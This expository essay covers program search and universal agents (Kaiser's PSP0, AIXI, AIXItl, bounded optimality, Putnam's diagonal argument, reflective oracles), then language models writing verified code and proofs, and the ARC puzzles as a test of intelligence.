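Kaiser's Fact 2 is that his agent will eventually behave optimally if a Turing machine can describe the environment and some agent is provably optimal there. In his proof, the environment eventually produces output that distinguishes it from every shorter program, so his agent finds the right model. Later, the size limit on its search exceeds the length of the optimal agent and its proof, and his agent adopts the optimal one.

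The time limit needs a small change before we can test this. At the hundredth event, *max time* is 100, so a model would have to print a hundred events in fewer than a hundred steps, which no Turing machine can do. Doubling the limit at each event would fix this for environments whose running time grows no faster than the limit.

Hutter has an example in which a wrong first action is irreversible. The agent chooses between two doors. Behind one it receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and behind the other it receives nothing, whatever it does. Kaiser's agent has a fixed first action, so there is a simple environment in which that action leads through the wrong door. Going through the other door is provably optimal, so the conditions of Fact 2 hold, but the agent falls further behind by 1 in every later cycle. One could reply that the agent does behave optimally afterwards, since its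 actions behind the wrong door make no difference. Fact 2 would then have to compare the agent only with what is still possible from its present position.

Even on this reading, the proof still fails when the evidence depends on what the agent tries. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives a reward of 2. An agent that always pulls the left lever sees exactly what it would see if the right lever gave nothing. Kaiser's preference for the best models is meant to deal with this, because the agent then assumes that the right lever gives a reward and tries it.

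But suppose the right lever really pays nothing. After 50 pulls, a program in which it starts paying 2 at the 51st pull still fits the history, and an agent could earn more in that program than in the true one. After 51 pulls, the same is true of a program in which payment starts at the 52nd, and this program is hardly any longer. Kaiser's agent chooses the best programs before it considers their length, so it never settles on the true one and may keep pulling the right lever forever. If it considered length first, it could make the opposite mistake and settle on a short program in which the right lever pays nothing when it really pays 2.

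No change to the search can make Fact 2 true, by an argument that *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses for another purpose. Kaiser's agent is a program, so an environment can contain a copy of it. The environment gives the copy the same history as the agent and compares their actions. The reward is 0 in every cycle until the actions first differ, and 1 in every cycle from then on. The agent always does what its program prescribes, so its action always matches the copy's and its reward is always 0. Any agent that starts with a different action gets a reward of 1 in every cycle, which is the maximum and is easy to prove. Unlike the agent behind the wrong door, Kaiser's agent could still do better at any time by acting differently once.

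A direct implementation of this environment takes longer to run than the agent allows for its models, because it has to carry out the agent's whole search. Raising the time limits also lengthens the search, so the implementation still exceeds them.

### AIXI

Kaiser offers his agent as a sketch and refers readers to Hutter for a detailed construction. Hutter's AIXI does not rely on a single model. In cycle k it chooses the action

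a_k = arg max_a max_p Σ_q 2^(−l(q)) · V(p, q).

Here q runs over all environment programs that would have responded to the agent's past actions with the inputs it received, and l(q) is the length of q in bits. Each policy p agrees with the agent's past actions and takes the action a next. V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect in q from now until the end of the agent's life. For each policy, AIXI adds up these rewards over all q, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length, and it takes the next action of the policy with the highest sum.

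Suppose only three programs still fit the history. For each program, the table shows what the best policy starting with each lever would earn.

| Length of program | Weight, relative to the shortest | Reward after left | Reward after right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 bits | 1/4 | 10 | 50 |
| 13 bits | 1/8 | 10 | 20 |
| Weighted sum | | 13.75 | 15 |

AIXI pulls the right lever, although the simplest explanation implies that it will get no reward. If both longer programs predicted an immediate reward and none comes, AIXI rules them out and pulls the left lever instead.

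The weights also stop AIXI from pulling a worthless lever forever. The programs in which the lever starts giving rewards at some later pull have a finite total weight, and each further pull without a reward rules out some of them. The weight of the remaining programs eventually becomes too small to justify giving up a guaranteed reward from the other lever. The drawback is that AIXI may give up after 50 pulls on a lever that would have given rewards from the 51st.

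AIXI can't avoid the problem of the two doors either. No single policy does well in both versions, so Hutter doesn't claim that AIXI comes close to the best possible result in every environment. He points out that robots face a similar problem. A robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out and then never again, so it can't learn from the mistake. He concludes that a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive at first.

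Hutter proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee is weak because every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. If two policies ever act differently after the same history, some computable environment produces that history and from then on gives reward only if the agent took the first policy's action, so the second policy does worse there. Hutter conjectures the stronger statement that AIXI is universally optimal.

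Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned a related ranking of agents into a numerical measure. They wanted a measure that applied equally to people, dogs, robots and programs, and they used rewards because one can't explain a task to an animal or to most machines. The intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum covers all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in it. An agent that earns 0.9 in an environment with K(μ) = 5 adds 0.9/32, or about 0.028, to its score. The same reward in an environment with K(μ) = 15 adds about 0.00003. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises the same kind of sum. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program computes K for every environment.

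### Agents with limited time

AIXI learns from as few interaction cycles as possible, regardless of how long the computation takes. Hutter illustrates this with a message encrypted so that reading it requires factoring a very large number. A short program can factor the number by trying every possible factor, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn to read such messages, although the program might run for longer than the age of the universe.

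His AIXItl is a bounded version that considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. In every cycle, each program outputs an action and a number w, its own estimate of the reward it can expect. AIXItl carries out the action of the program with the highest w.

A program that always claimed a million would win every time, so AIXItl admits a program p only if it has a proof that p never overrates itself:

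for every cycle and every history, w ≤ V(p, ξ),

where V(p, ξ) is the weighted sum of rewards that AIXI uses. Hutter already had this condition in his first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In Kaiser's terms it is a specification, and AIXItl begins with an exhaustive search for programs that provably meet it, using proofs up to a certain length.

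Programs can meet the condition even though nobody can compute V(p, ξ) exactly. If rewards are never negative, a program can run a few environments for a limited time and add up their weighted rewards. Including more environments could not lower this total, so the program can output it without overstating V(p, ξ).

The preparation takes about L² · 2^L steps for proofs of L bits, which is about 10^307 steps for proofs of 1,000 bits. Each cycle takes about 2^l · t steps for programs of l bits with t steps for each. With 20-bit programs and a million steps for each, a cycle takes about 10^12 steps, or 17 minutes on a computer that carries out a billion steps a second. With 100-bit programs, it takes 4 × 10^19 years.

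AIXItl always acts on an estimate of future reward at least as high as that of any program within its limits that has a short enough proof. Hutter admits that a program may act well without a high estimate that can be proved justified, in which case AIXItl ignores it. Programs also have to continue what others have begun, and may do badly, as a chess player may when taking over someone else's game halfway through.

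Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took a different approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They thought that AI had relied too much on perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every moment even if no machine can work it out in time. They looked instead for the best program for a given machine M in a given environment E:

l* = arg max_l V(l, M, E),

where l runs over the programs that M can run. A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists. It may often act wrongly, as long as no other program would do better on the same machine.

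The main example is a machine that sorts mail. Letters on a belt pass a camera, and a program has to recognise each postcode in time to send the letter to the right bin. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are three recognition methods.

| Method | Time needed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.1 seconds | 70% |
| Medium | 0.3 seconds | 85% |
| Slow | 1 second | 95% |

If the machine has half a second for each letter, the medium method is best, because the slow one never finishes. If it has only 0.2 seconds for half of the letters and doesn't know in advance which, the medium method alone sorts 42.5% correctly and the quick method alone sorts 70%. Running the quick method first and replacing its answer if the medium one finishes in time gives 77.5%. On a machine twice as fast, the slow method would be best if every letter allowed half a second.

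Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard that, like Hutter's guarantee for his search algorithm, allows for a constant factor. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on tasks that are difficult enough as any program does on the original machine.

A bounded-optimal program for sorting letters doesn't have to compare all possible programs as it runs, because its designers have already done so. But the designers must know what kind of mail will arrive and how often. AIXI has to work without such knowledge, so it needs a large class of environments.

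### Putnam's diagonal argument

An agent that can learn any computable environment can't itself be computable. Putnam found the underlying argument in 1963, when he criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for learning from experience. He thought such rules should eventually detect every computable pattern and be computable themselves. In Sterkenburg's version of the argument, no predictor of zeros and ones can meet both requirements.

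The proof works like Legg's argument about predictors, except that we always choose a digit whose forecast probability is at most one half. For example, Laplace's rule estimates the probability that the next digit is 1 as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of digits so far and k is the number of ones among them. If we choose 0 whenever both digits are equally likely, we get the following.

| Digits so far | Probability of 1 | Next digit |
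|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

Laplace's rule never learns the sequence 010101…, which is generated by always choosing the digit the rule considers less likely, or 0 when there is a tie. The rule loses at least one bit per digit, while a program that prints the sequence loses nothing. A better predictor would learn this sequence, but the same method, applied to that predictor, generates another sequence that it never learns. Each of these sequences is computable because the predictor used to generate it is computable.

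An average over all computable predictors, weighted as described earlier, does learn every computable sequence, so it isn't computable. The difficulty is in listing the predictors, because no program can pick out exactly those programs that always produce a forecast.

Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin avoided this difficulty by also admitting programs that may get stuck and print nothing more. One can list all of these programs, and their weighted average belongs to the same class. A program can approximate the probability this average gives to any sequence from below, with estimates that never fall. This does not fully answer Putnam, because a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can fall even as the estimates rise. If the estimates so far are 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. It falls to 0.25 if the denominator rises to 0.8, then increases to 0.75 if the numerator rises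 to 0.6. The forecasts are therefore only limit-computable.

Sterkenburg shows that if a program could approximate the forecasts themselves from below, we could defeat them as before. We print ones until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeds one half. This must happen eventually, because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable. The true probability is at least as high as the estimate, so we print a 0 and start again. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor always gives the next 0 a probability below one half.

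Allowing all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because a predictor that learned everything they can generate would also lie outside that class. The same is true at every higher level. Ord points out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, so a stronger machine can cover a weaker class without contradiction. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues this line of work with limits on computable inductive logics.

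Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) nevertheless argues that Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of induction, and treats his predictor as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that anyone who uses an approximation has to decide when to stop improving it. If a program makes this decision, the resulting predictor is computable and so fails on some computable sequence. He adds that, with a suitable choice of universal machine, any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, so the advice to approximate it doesn't exclude any computable method.

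His objection is convincing as far as practical advice goes. The theory still describes precisely what unlimited computing would achieve, and Hutter argues in its defence that a formal theory can be a step towards a solution even if nobody can compute it.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter used the environment that contains a copy of the agent to prove that AIXI isn't computable. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be a program with some weight in its calculations, say 1/1,000. AIXI would earn nothing there and would learn to expect nothing from its own policy, so its expected average reward would fall below 1/1,000. But it would calculate that a different action earns 1 per cycle in this environment and is therefore worth at least 1/1,000. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would have to depart from its own policy, which is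 impossible. The same environment refutes Fact 2 for Kaiser's agent, which is computable. Because AIXI is optimal by definition, in its case the environment refutes the assumption that it is computable.

For any fixed lifetime, AIXI's policy is a finite table that some program can store, but no single program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

Leike and Hutter thought an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. They placed several versions of AIXI on a scale of computability, where level 1 is computable and level 2 is limit-computable. Level 3 contains what a machine could compute in the limit if it could also look up answers to the halting problem. Level 4 adds answers to the halting problem for machines that can do such lookups. The table gives an upper limit on the level of each version.

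| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite life | 3 | 2 |
| Endless life, Hutter's definition | 4 | 3 |
| Endless life, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

When two actions are equally good, improving the estimates of their values may never show whether one is slightly better. An agent that tolerates a small loss can still choose either.

The revision deals with environment programs that stop producing output. Hutter's definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent using Hutter's definition chooses the 0.01. Under the revised definition, which counts all rewards, it chooses the 1. The revised definition is also easier to approximate. By using it and allowing the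 agent to fall short of optimal by a small margin, Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable agent with an infinite lifetime.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes another limit-computable agent, which also explores. On average, it eventually does as well as possible from its current position, which is the lenient reading of Kaiser's Fact 2. No computable agent can achieve this in all computable environments, because for every such agent there is a computable environment that contains a copy of it.

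### Agents that meet others like themselves

AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute. No program can compute AIXI itself, so these environments can't include another AIXI. If two AIXI agents play a guessing game, neither gives any weight to its actual environment, and the theorems about learning don't apply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this the grain-of-truth problem.

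In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a solution called the reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a machine's questions. This one answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some value, even if the program consults the same oracle. A program could try to cause a contradiction by asking whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then doing the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the value in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so either answer is allowed.

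AIXI agents with access to a reflective oracle can have environments that contain other agents of the same kind. Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. The agent is then no harder to compute than its environments, so the diagonal argument no longer excludes it from its own class of environments. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but one with the serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power. It is therefore unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own software.

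Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also learns its own policy. It predicts its later actions and plans only one step ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes work that uses reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for this agent too, and introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

Hutter's model gives the agent and the environment separate work tapes, so it also excludes environments that can read or change the agent's calculations, although a real computer is part of the world it acts in. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) would restrict the theory to finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. This removes the difficulties of infinite classes, but an agent with more memory and time may still be able to simulate a smaller one and predict its actions. Hibbard therefore proposes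 agents that model themselves and take into account that others may predict them.

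## Finding programs together with proofs in practice

Kaiser thought that running PSP0 directly would take far too long, so he spent most of his chapter on a programming language and a style of proof that might make program search practical. His approach resembles deductive program synthesis, in which one proves that a solution exists and then extracts a program from the proof.

### Reading a program off a proof

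PSP0 treats the machine and its proof as two separate texts. Cordell Green, in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), had a computer search only for a proof that every input has an output meeting the requirements. The proof has to construct such an output, and Green's method records it. Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger extended the technique in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1980), where pieces of the program are attached to the corresponding lines of the proof.

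For the maximum of two numbers, the theorem is

∀a ∀b ∃z (z ≥ a ∧ z ≥ b ∧ (z = a ∨ z = b)).

The last condition stops z from being some larger number. The proof has two cases.

| Case | Choice of z | What we have to check |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ b | a | a ≥ a, a ≥ b and a = a |
| a < b | b | b ≥ a, b ≥ b and b = b |

The first two columns are the program, which returns a if a ≥ b and b otherwise. The last column is the proof that the program is correct.

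Proofs by induction give programs that repeat a step. To prove that every pack of cards can be sorted, we can assume we can sort n cards and show how to insert one more. This proof gives insertion sort, which moves each card left past the larger ones. A proof that splits the pack and merges the sorted halves gives merge sort. Two proofs of the same theorem can therefore give programs that run at very different speeds.

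Some proofs that an output exists don't contain a program for computing it. Suppose z should be 1 if a program p stops and 0 if it doesn't. Such a z exists because p either stops or runs forever. But a program taken from this proof would have to test whether p stops, which no machine can do for every p. Deductive synthesis therefore needs constructive proofs, which only distinguish cases that a program can tell apart.

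The technique saves us from searching for the machine separately, but we still have to find the proof. Even for the maximum of a and b, a theorem prover has to find a proof that compares them.

### Kaiser's programming language

Kaiser wanted programs that people could read and reason about, so he replaced Turing machines with typed term rewriting. A program in this language is a list of rules for replacing one expression with another. For example, two rules are enough to join two lists:

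concat(Nil, x) → x

concat(x :: y, z) → x :: concat(y, z)

Nil is the empty list, and x :: y is the list that starts with x and continues with the list y. With T for true and F for false, the rules join two one-element lists as follows:

concat(T :: Nil, F :: Nil) → T :: concat(Nil, F :: Nil) → T :: F :: Nil.

Every expression has a type, such as whole number or list, and the system rejects meaningless combinations like 1 + T. Types also help with proofs because they determine what forms a value can take. Every list is either Nil or x :: y, so a proof about all lists needs only two cases.

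Kaiser also described a parser that accepts commands in simplified English, and a way to translate the rules into C. He showed how the system could speed up programs by rewriting their rules. For instance, if concat handles two elements at a time, it calls itself half as often on long lists.

### Proof as a game

Kaiser thought the usual picture of a proof, as a list of statements that follow from one another, was good for checking proofs but not for finding them. He preferred to treat a proof as a game between Eloise, who tries to prove a formula, and Abelard, who tries to refute it. Eloise chooses the object when the formula begins with "there is", and chooses one side when it is an "or". Abelard does the same for "for every" and "and". The formula is true if Eloise has a strategy that wins whatever Abelard does.

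His example is the claim that there is a number smaller than 3 and there is a number smaller than 2, where the numbers start at 0. Abelard moves first and chooses one half of the claim. Eloise wins either way, by answering 2 if he chooses the first half and 0 if he chooses the second. If the second half asked for a number smaller than 0, Abelard would choose it and Eloise would have no answer.

In the game for the maximum of two numbers, Abelard chooses a and b, and Eloise must answer with z. Her winning strategy gives a suitable z for every a and b, so it contains a program that computes the maximum. Kaiser's game can search for programs because it lets Eloise look for a function step by step. She can try a constant, one of the function's arguments, or a call to another function, and the system adds the matching rewrite rules.

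Induction deals with the infinitely many choices Abelard may have. Suppose f has the rules f(Nil) → Nil and f(x :: y) → f(y), and Eloise claims that f(v) = Nil for every list v. If Abelard chooses Nil for v, the claim becomes Nil = Nil and he loses. If he chooses x :: y, it becomes f(y) = Nil, which is the original claim with another variable. He can repeat this move forever, but under Kaiser's rules a player who keeps repeating a move in this way loses.

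Formulas that begin ∃x ∀y are harder. Eloise's x has to work for every y, but if the players build x and y in alternate steps, she could adapt x to the part of y she has already seen. Kaiser therefore limits how much of the play each player can see.

Kaiser expected people to help with the search. Its moves resemble the steps of human reasoning, so a user can see where a proof is stuck and suggest a lemma or a new function. Users can also add strategies, such as trying a few simple examples before attempting a proof, or special procedures for solving equations. A strategy is a function expressible in the language, so the system could in principle search for a better one, as in his self-improving loop.

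Kaiser worked through small examples of rewriting, parsing, compiling and playing the game, and referred readers to a website with an implementation. He gave no test results showing which programs the system could find or how long it took. He called the system a work in progress and still had to build its library of basic knowledge. He hoped it would generate simple programs automatically, but left open whether anyone could define heuristics good enough for complex ones.

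### Language models as provers

Language models can now supply such heuristics. A model proposes a program and a proof, and a checker accepts or rejects them. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on this task in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They define "vericoding" as writing verified code from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. Besides Lean, they used Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. A model normally had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

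| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The benchmark's headline figures come from the last column, but no single model achieved them. The Lean row excludes 4,006 FVAPPS tasks because their specifications are weaker.

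The languages differ in how much of the proof a model has to write. Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by going through the list and storing the largest number so far. The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true at every pass. Here the invariant is that after i numbers, the stored number is the largest of the first i. In Dafny and Verus, the model writes the invariant and an automatic solver tries to prove that each pass preserves it. In Lean, the model usually has to direct more of the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus with a "search barrier" in Lean.

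Verus is harder than Dafny, although both use a solver, partly because numbers in Rust have a maximum size and a proof has to show that no calculation exceeds it. Dafny's numbers have no maximum. Bursuc and colleagues add that Verus is newer, so models have seen less of it. They suspect that models do badly in Lean mostly because their training concentrated on mathematics rather than on programs. The set-up may also have contributed, because the models saw what was left to prove only five times per task, whereas a person using Lean sees it constantly.

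Writing a program was usually easier than proving it correct. In *VERINA*, which has 189 Lean tasks, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% in one try but found proofs for only 4.9%. The best proof rate with up to 64 rounds of revision was 20.1%.

### From 14% to every theorem

Proof rates have since risen sharply. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of competitive-programming problems in Rust that appeared in May 2026. The benchmark's creators had given ten models one attempt at each task. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 92% of the problems but, when given the specification and the code, produced an accepted Verus proof for only 14%.

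Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, which was testing its own verification tool, translated the specifications and code of 1,007 problems into Lean. This gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours at a cost of $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes.

One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly moves the last digit of *cur* to the end of *res*:

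| Step | cur | res |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 0 | 321 |

The model had to find an invariant that links every row to the final answer. It chose the statement that neither number is negative and that continuing from the current row, using the specification's definition of reversal, gives the expected result. It wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines, in roughly two minutes. Even if those lines averaged only 20 characters, an exhaustive search would have more than 10^6,000 texts of the same length to search through.

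The jump from 14% to 100% has several causes. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and it could submit each proof up to 40 times and test drafts in Lean between submissions. To separate these effects, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave it the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts, so revision made a large difference even with the same model. The Verus proofs were already public, so it may have remembered some, but nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems.

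The model in this experiment received the program and had to find only the proof, which is half of the problem in Kaiser's terms. When Sosso and colleagues had models write the program as well, the best system proved its programs correct for 92.3% of the sound specifications they used. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports success on 725 of 782 tasks in DafnyBench, an older collection of Dafny tasks. The best model in June 2024 solved 68%.

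### Scores that mean less than they seem to

A weak specification makes a task easier. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the FVAPPS tasks that Bursuc and colleagues had set aside, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks. In a sample of successful solutions from all three languages, they found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In these cases, the models still solved Kaiser's problem for the formulas they received, but the formulas did not describe the intended tasks.

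The checker may even accept a program without any proof of what it computes. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing programs in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of exercises, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated any condition on their result, and only 1.9% referred to a definition in a specification. For the rest, Dafny checked things like whether the program was well formed and would stop, and it assumed the test cases' expected results.

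Requiring every proof to refer to the specification isn't enough either, because the specification can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues built a system with this requirement, and 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result that isn't negative, so a program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still satisfy it.

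Faulty specifications can also make scores too low, because no system can prove a program correct against a specification that no program can meet. Sosso and colleagues audited the specifications in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark. Under its official rules, their best system completed 59 of the 161 tasks (36.6%) from beginning to end, far below the 92.3% for programs with sound specifications.

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for whole collections of code, lets a system submit a machine-checked proof that no program can meet a specification. Kaiser could add the same option to PSP0, which now searches for ever when a formula has no solution. PSP0 would then also search for a proof that no suitable machine exists, and would stop whenever such a proof exists.

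### Machine-written mathematics

Research mathematics provides harder tests of proof search. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an early version of its model Astra had found on ten long-standing problems. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean, according to the announcement as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs had no unproved steps. The model formalised arguments it had already found, whereas Kaiser's PSP0 goes through formal proofs from the start. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

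For its much larger October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. These figures don't give a success rate because OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains.

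Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a formal version. Readers still depend on experts to check the rest. OpenAI had already said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

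Even when a manuscript has a Lean proof, mathematicians have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem claimed in the manuscript and that the result is new.

The formally checked results are good evidence that a machine can find long proofs without trying most of the shorter ones. We can't infer from them how hard proof search is in general, because they cover only problems the model solved.

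### What the systems leave to people

If someone supplies a correct formula, current systems can often find a short program and a proof that the program satisfies it, which is what Kaiser asked for. But they don't have PSP0's guarantee of eventually finding any solution that exists. People still have to decide when to give up, which Kaiser left out of his model. Serbanuta and colleagues, for example, allowed three hours and 40 submissions per theorem.

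People also have to write the formula or at least approve it. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for only 48% of the competitive-programming problems. *VeriContest* (2026), which introduced those problems, had at least two experts review each one and tested the specifications against wrong answers. Serbanuta and colleagues relied on that work, and they don't yet know how well their results apply to customers' software, where someone has to write the specification from scratch. They trusted only Lean proofs that used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

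Kaiser also wanted the search to get better with practice. In the main run by Serbanuta and colleagues, the agents could consult proofs that Lean had already accepted for other theorems, so earlier work could help with later problems. Humans still controlled the procedure for using those proofs, and the researchers revised its instructions themselves after the run.

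## Whether general intelligence is program search

Kaiser wanted more from program search than correct software. He wrote that once his self-improving loop had found a good enough search procedure, people could use that procedure as an artificial general intelligence. Someone who believes that intelligence is program search could mean any of three things:

- One can write down any solution an intelligent system finds as a program.
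- Intelligent systems find their solutions by searching through programs.
- A good enough program searcher would be generally intelligent.

The Church-Turing thesis supports at most the claim that solutions can be written as programs. It concerns which functions machines can compute, not how anyone finds the right machine. A child who learns to tie her shoes ends up with a method that a program could reproduce, but she may have learned it by trying several methods or by copying her father. To find out whether intelligent systems search through programs, or whether a system that did so would be intelligent, we have to study actual systems.

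### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new situations differ from those it learned from. He thought skill alone was poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as high as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data.

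Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn an unfamiliar game. One plays well after 20 rounds and the other after 20,000. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, even if both end up with the same program. He similarly argues that a person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, while a chess program's skill may only reflect the intelligence of its programmers.

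Chollet distinguishes a "skill program" from the "intelligent system" that produces it. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the trained network is a skill program. Likewise, Kaiser's PSP0 is an intelligent system, and the card-sorting machine it returns is a skill program.

Kaiser also took learning to be the core of intelligence, but he measures it by how quickly a search procedure solves problems, while Chollet is mainly concerned with how much experience a system needs. An exhaustive search that found the right program from three examples would use very little experience, even if it ran for longer than the age of the universe. Chollet discusses efficiency in computing time separately, and his definition could rate such a search highly unless time were also limited.

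They also start from different information. Kaiser's search is given a formula that defines which machines count as solutions, while Chollet's systems have to infer what a good response is from scores and other feedback on their responses.

Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also applies regardless of whether a system sets its own goals.

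### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that Chollet thought people are born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

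For example, suppose a row of four cells, red-black-black-black, turns into black-black-black-red. The rule could be to mirror the row or to move the red cell to the right-hand end. If the new row is black-red-black-black, mirroring gives black-black-red-black and moving gives black-black-black-red. More examples would rule out one of these, but several programs usually fit the examples. Chollet did not expect the shortest of them to work well on new grids.

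Chollet suggested that researchers treat ARC as a test of program synthesis. They could design a small programming language for grids, search for programs that reproduce the examples, and run the three most promising ones on the new grid. The winner of the first big competition, in 2020, did roughly this. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

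*Modular Learning and Reasoning on ARC* (Banburski and Alford, 2021) describes some of these operations, such as moving shapes to a corner, colouring cells and resizing the result to a guessed size. Banburski remarked that this didn't feel at all like general intelligence. The search also grows quickly with program length. With 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four and 10^20 sequences of ten. Banburski and Alford used a neural network to guide the search towards promising programs.

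Language models made it possible to search for programs in a much richer language. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He ran them on the examples and used the results to choose among them. This method solved about half of the puzzles he tried from a public set. Nobody had to decide in advance which operations on grids would matter, though the model had learned to program from code people wrote.

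Other systems did well without writing any explicit program. The breakthrough in the 2024 competition was test-time training, in which a neural network briefly trains on a puzzle's examples before answering. A system using this method scored 53.5% on the private puzzles. The competition then moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the 2025 winner combined test-time training with many artificial puzzles and scored 24%.

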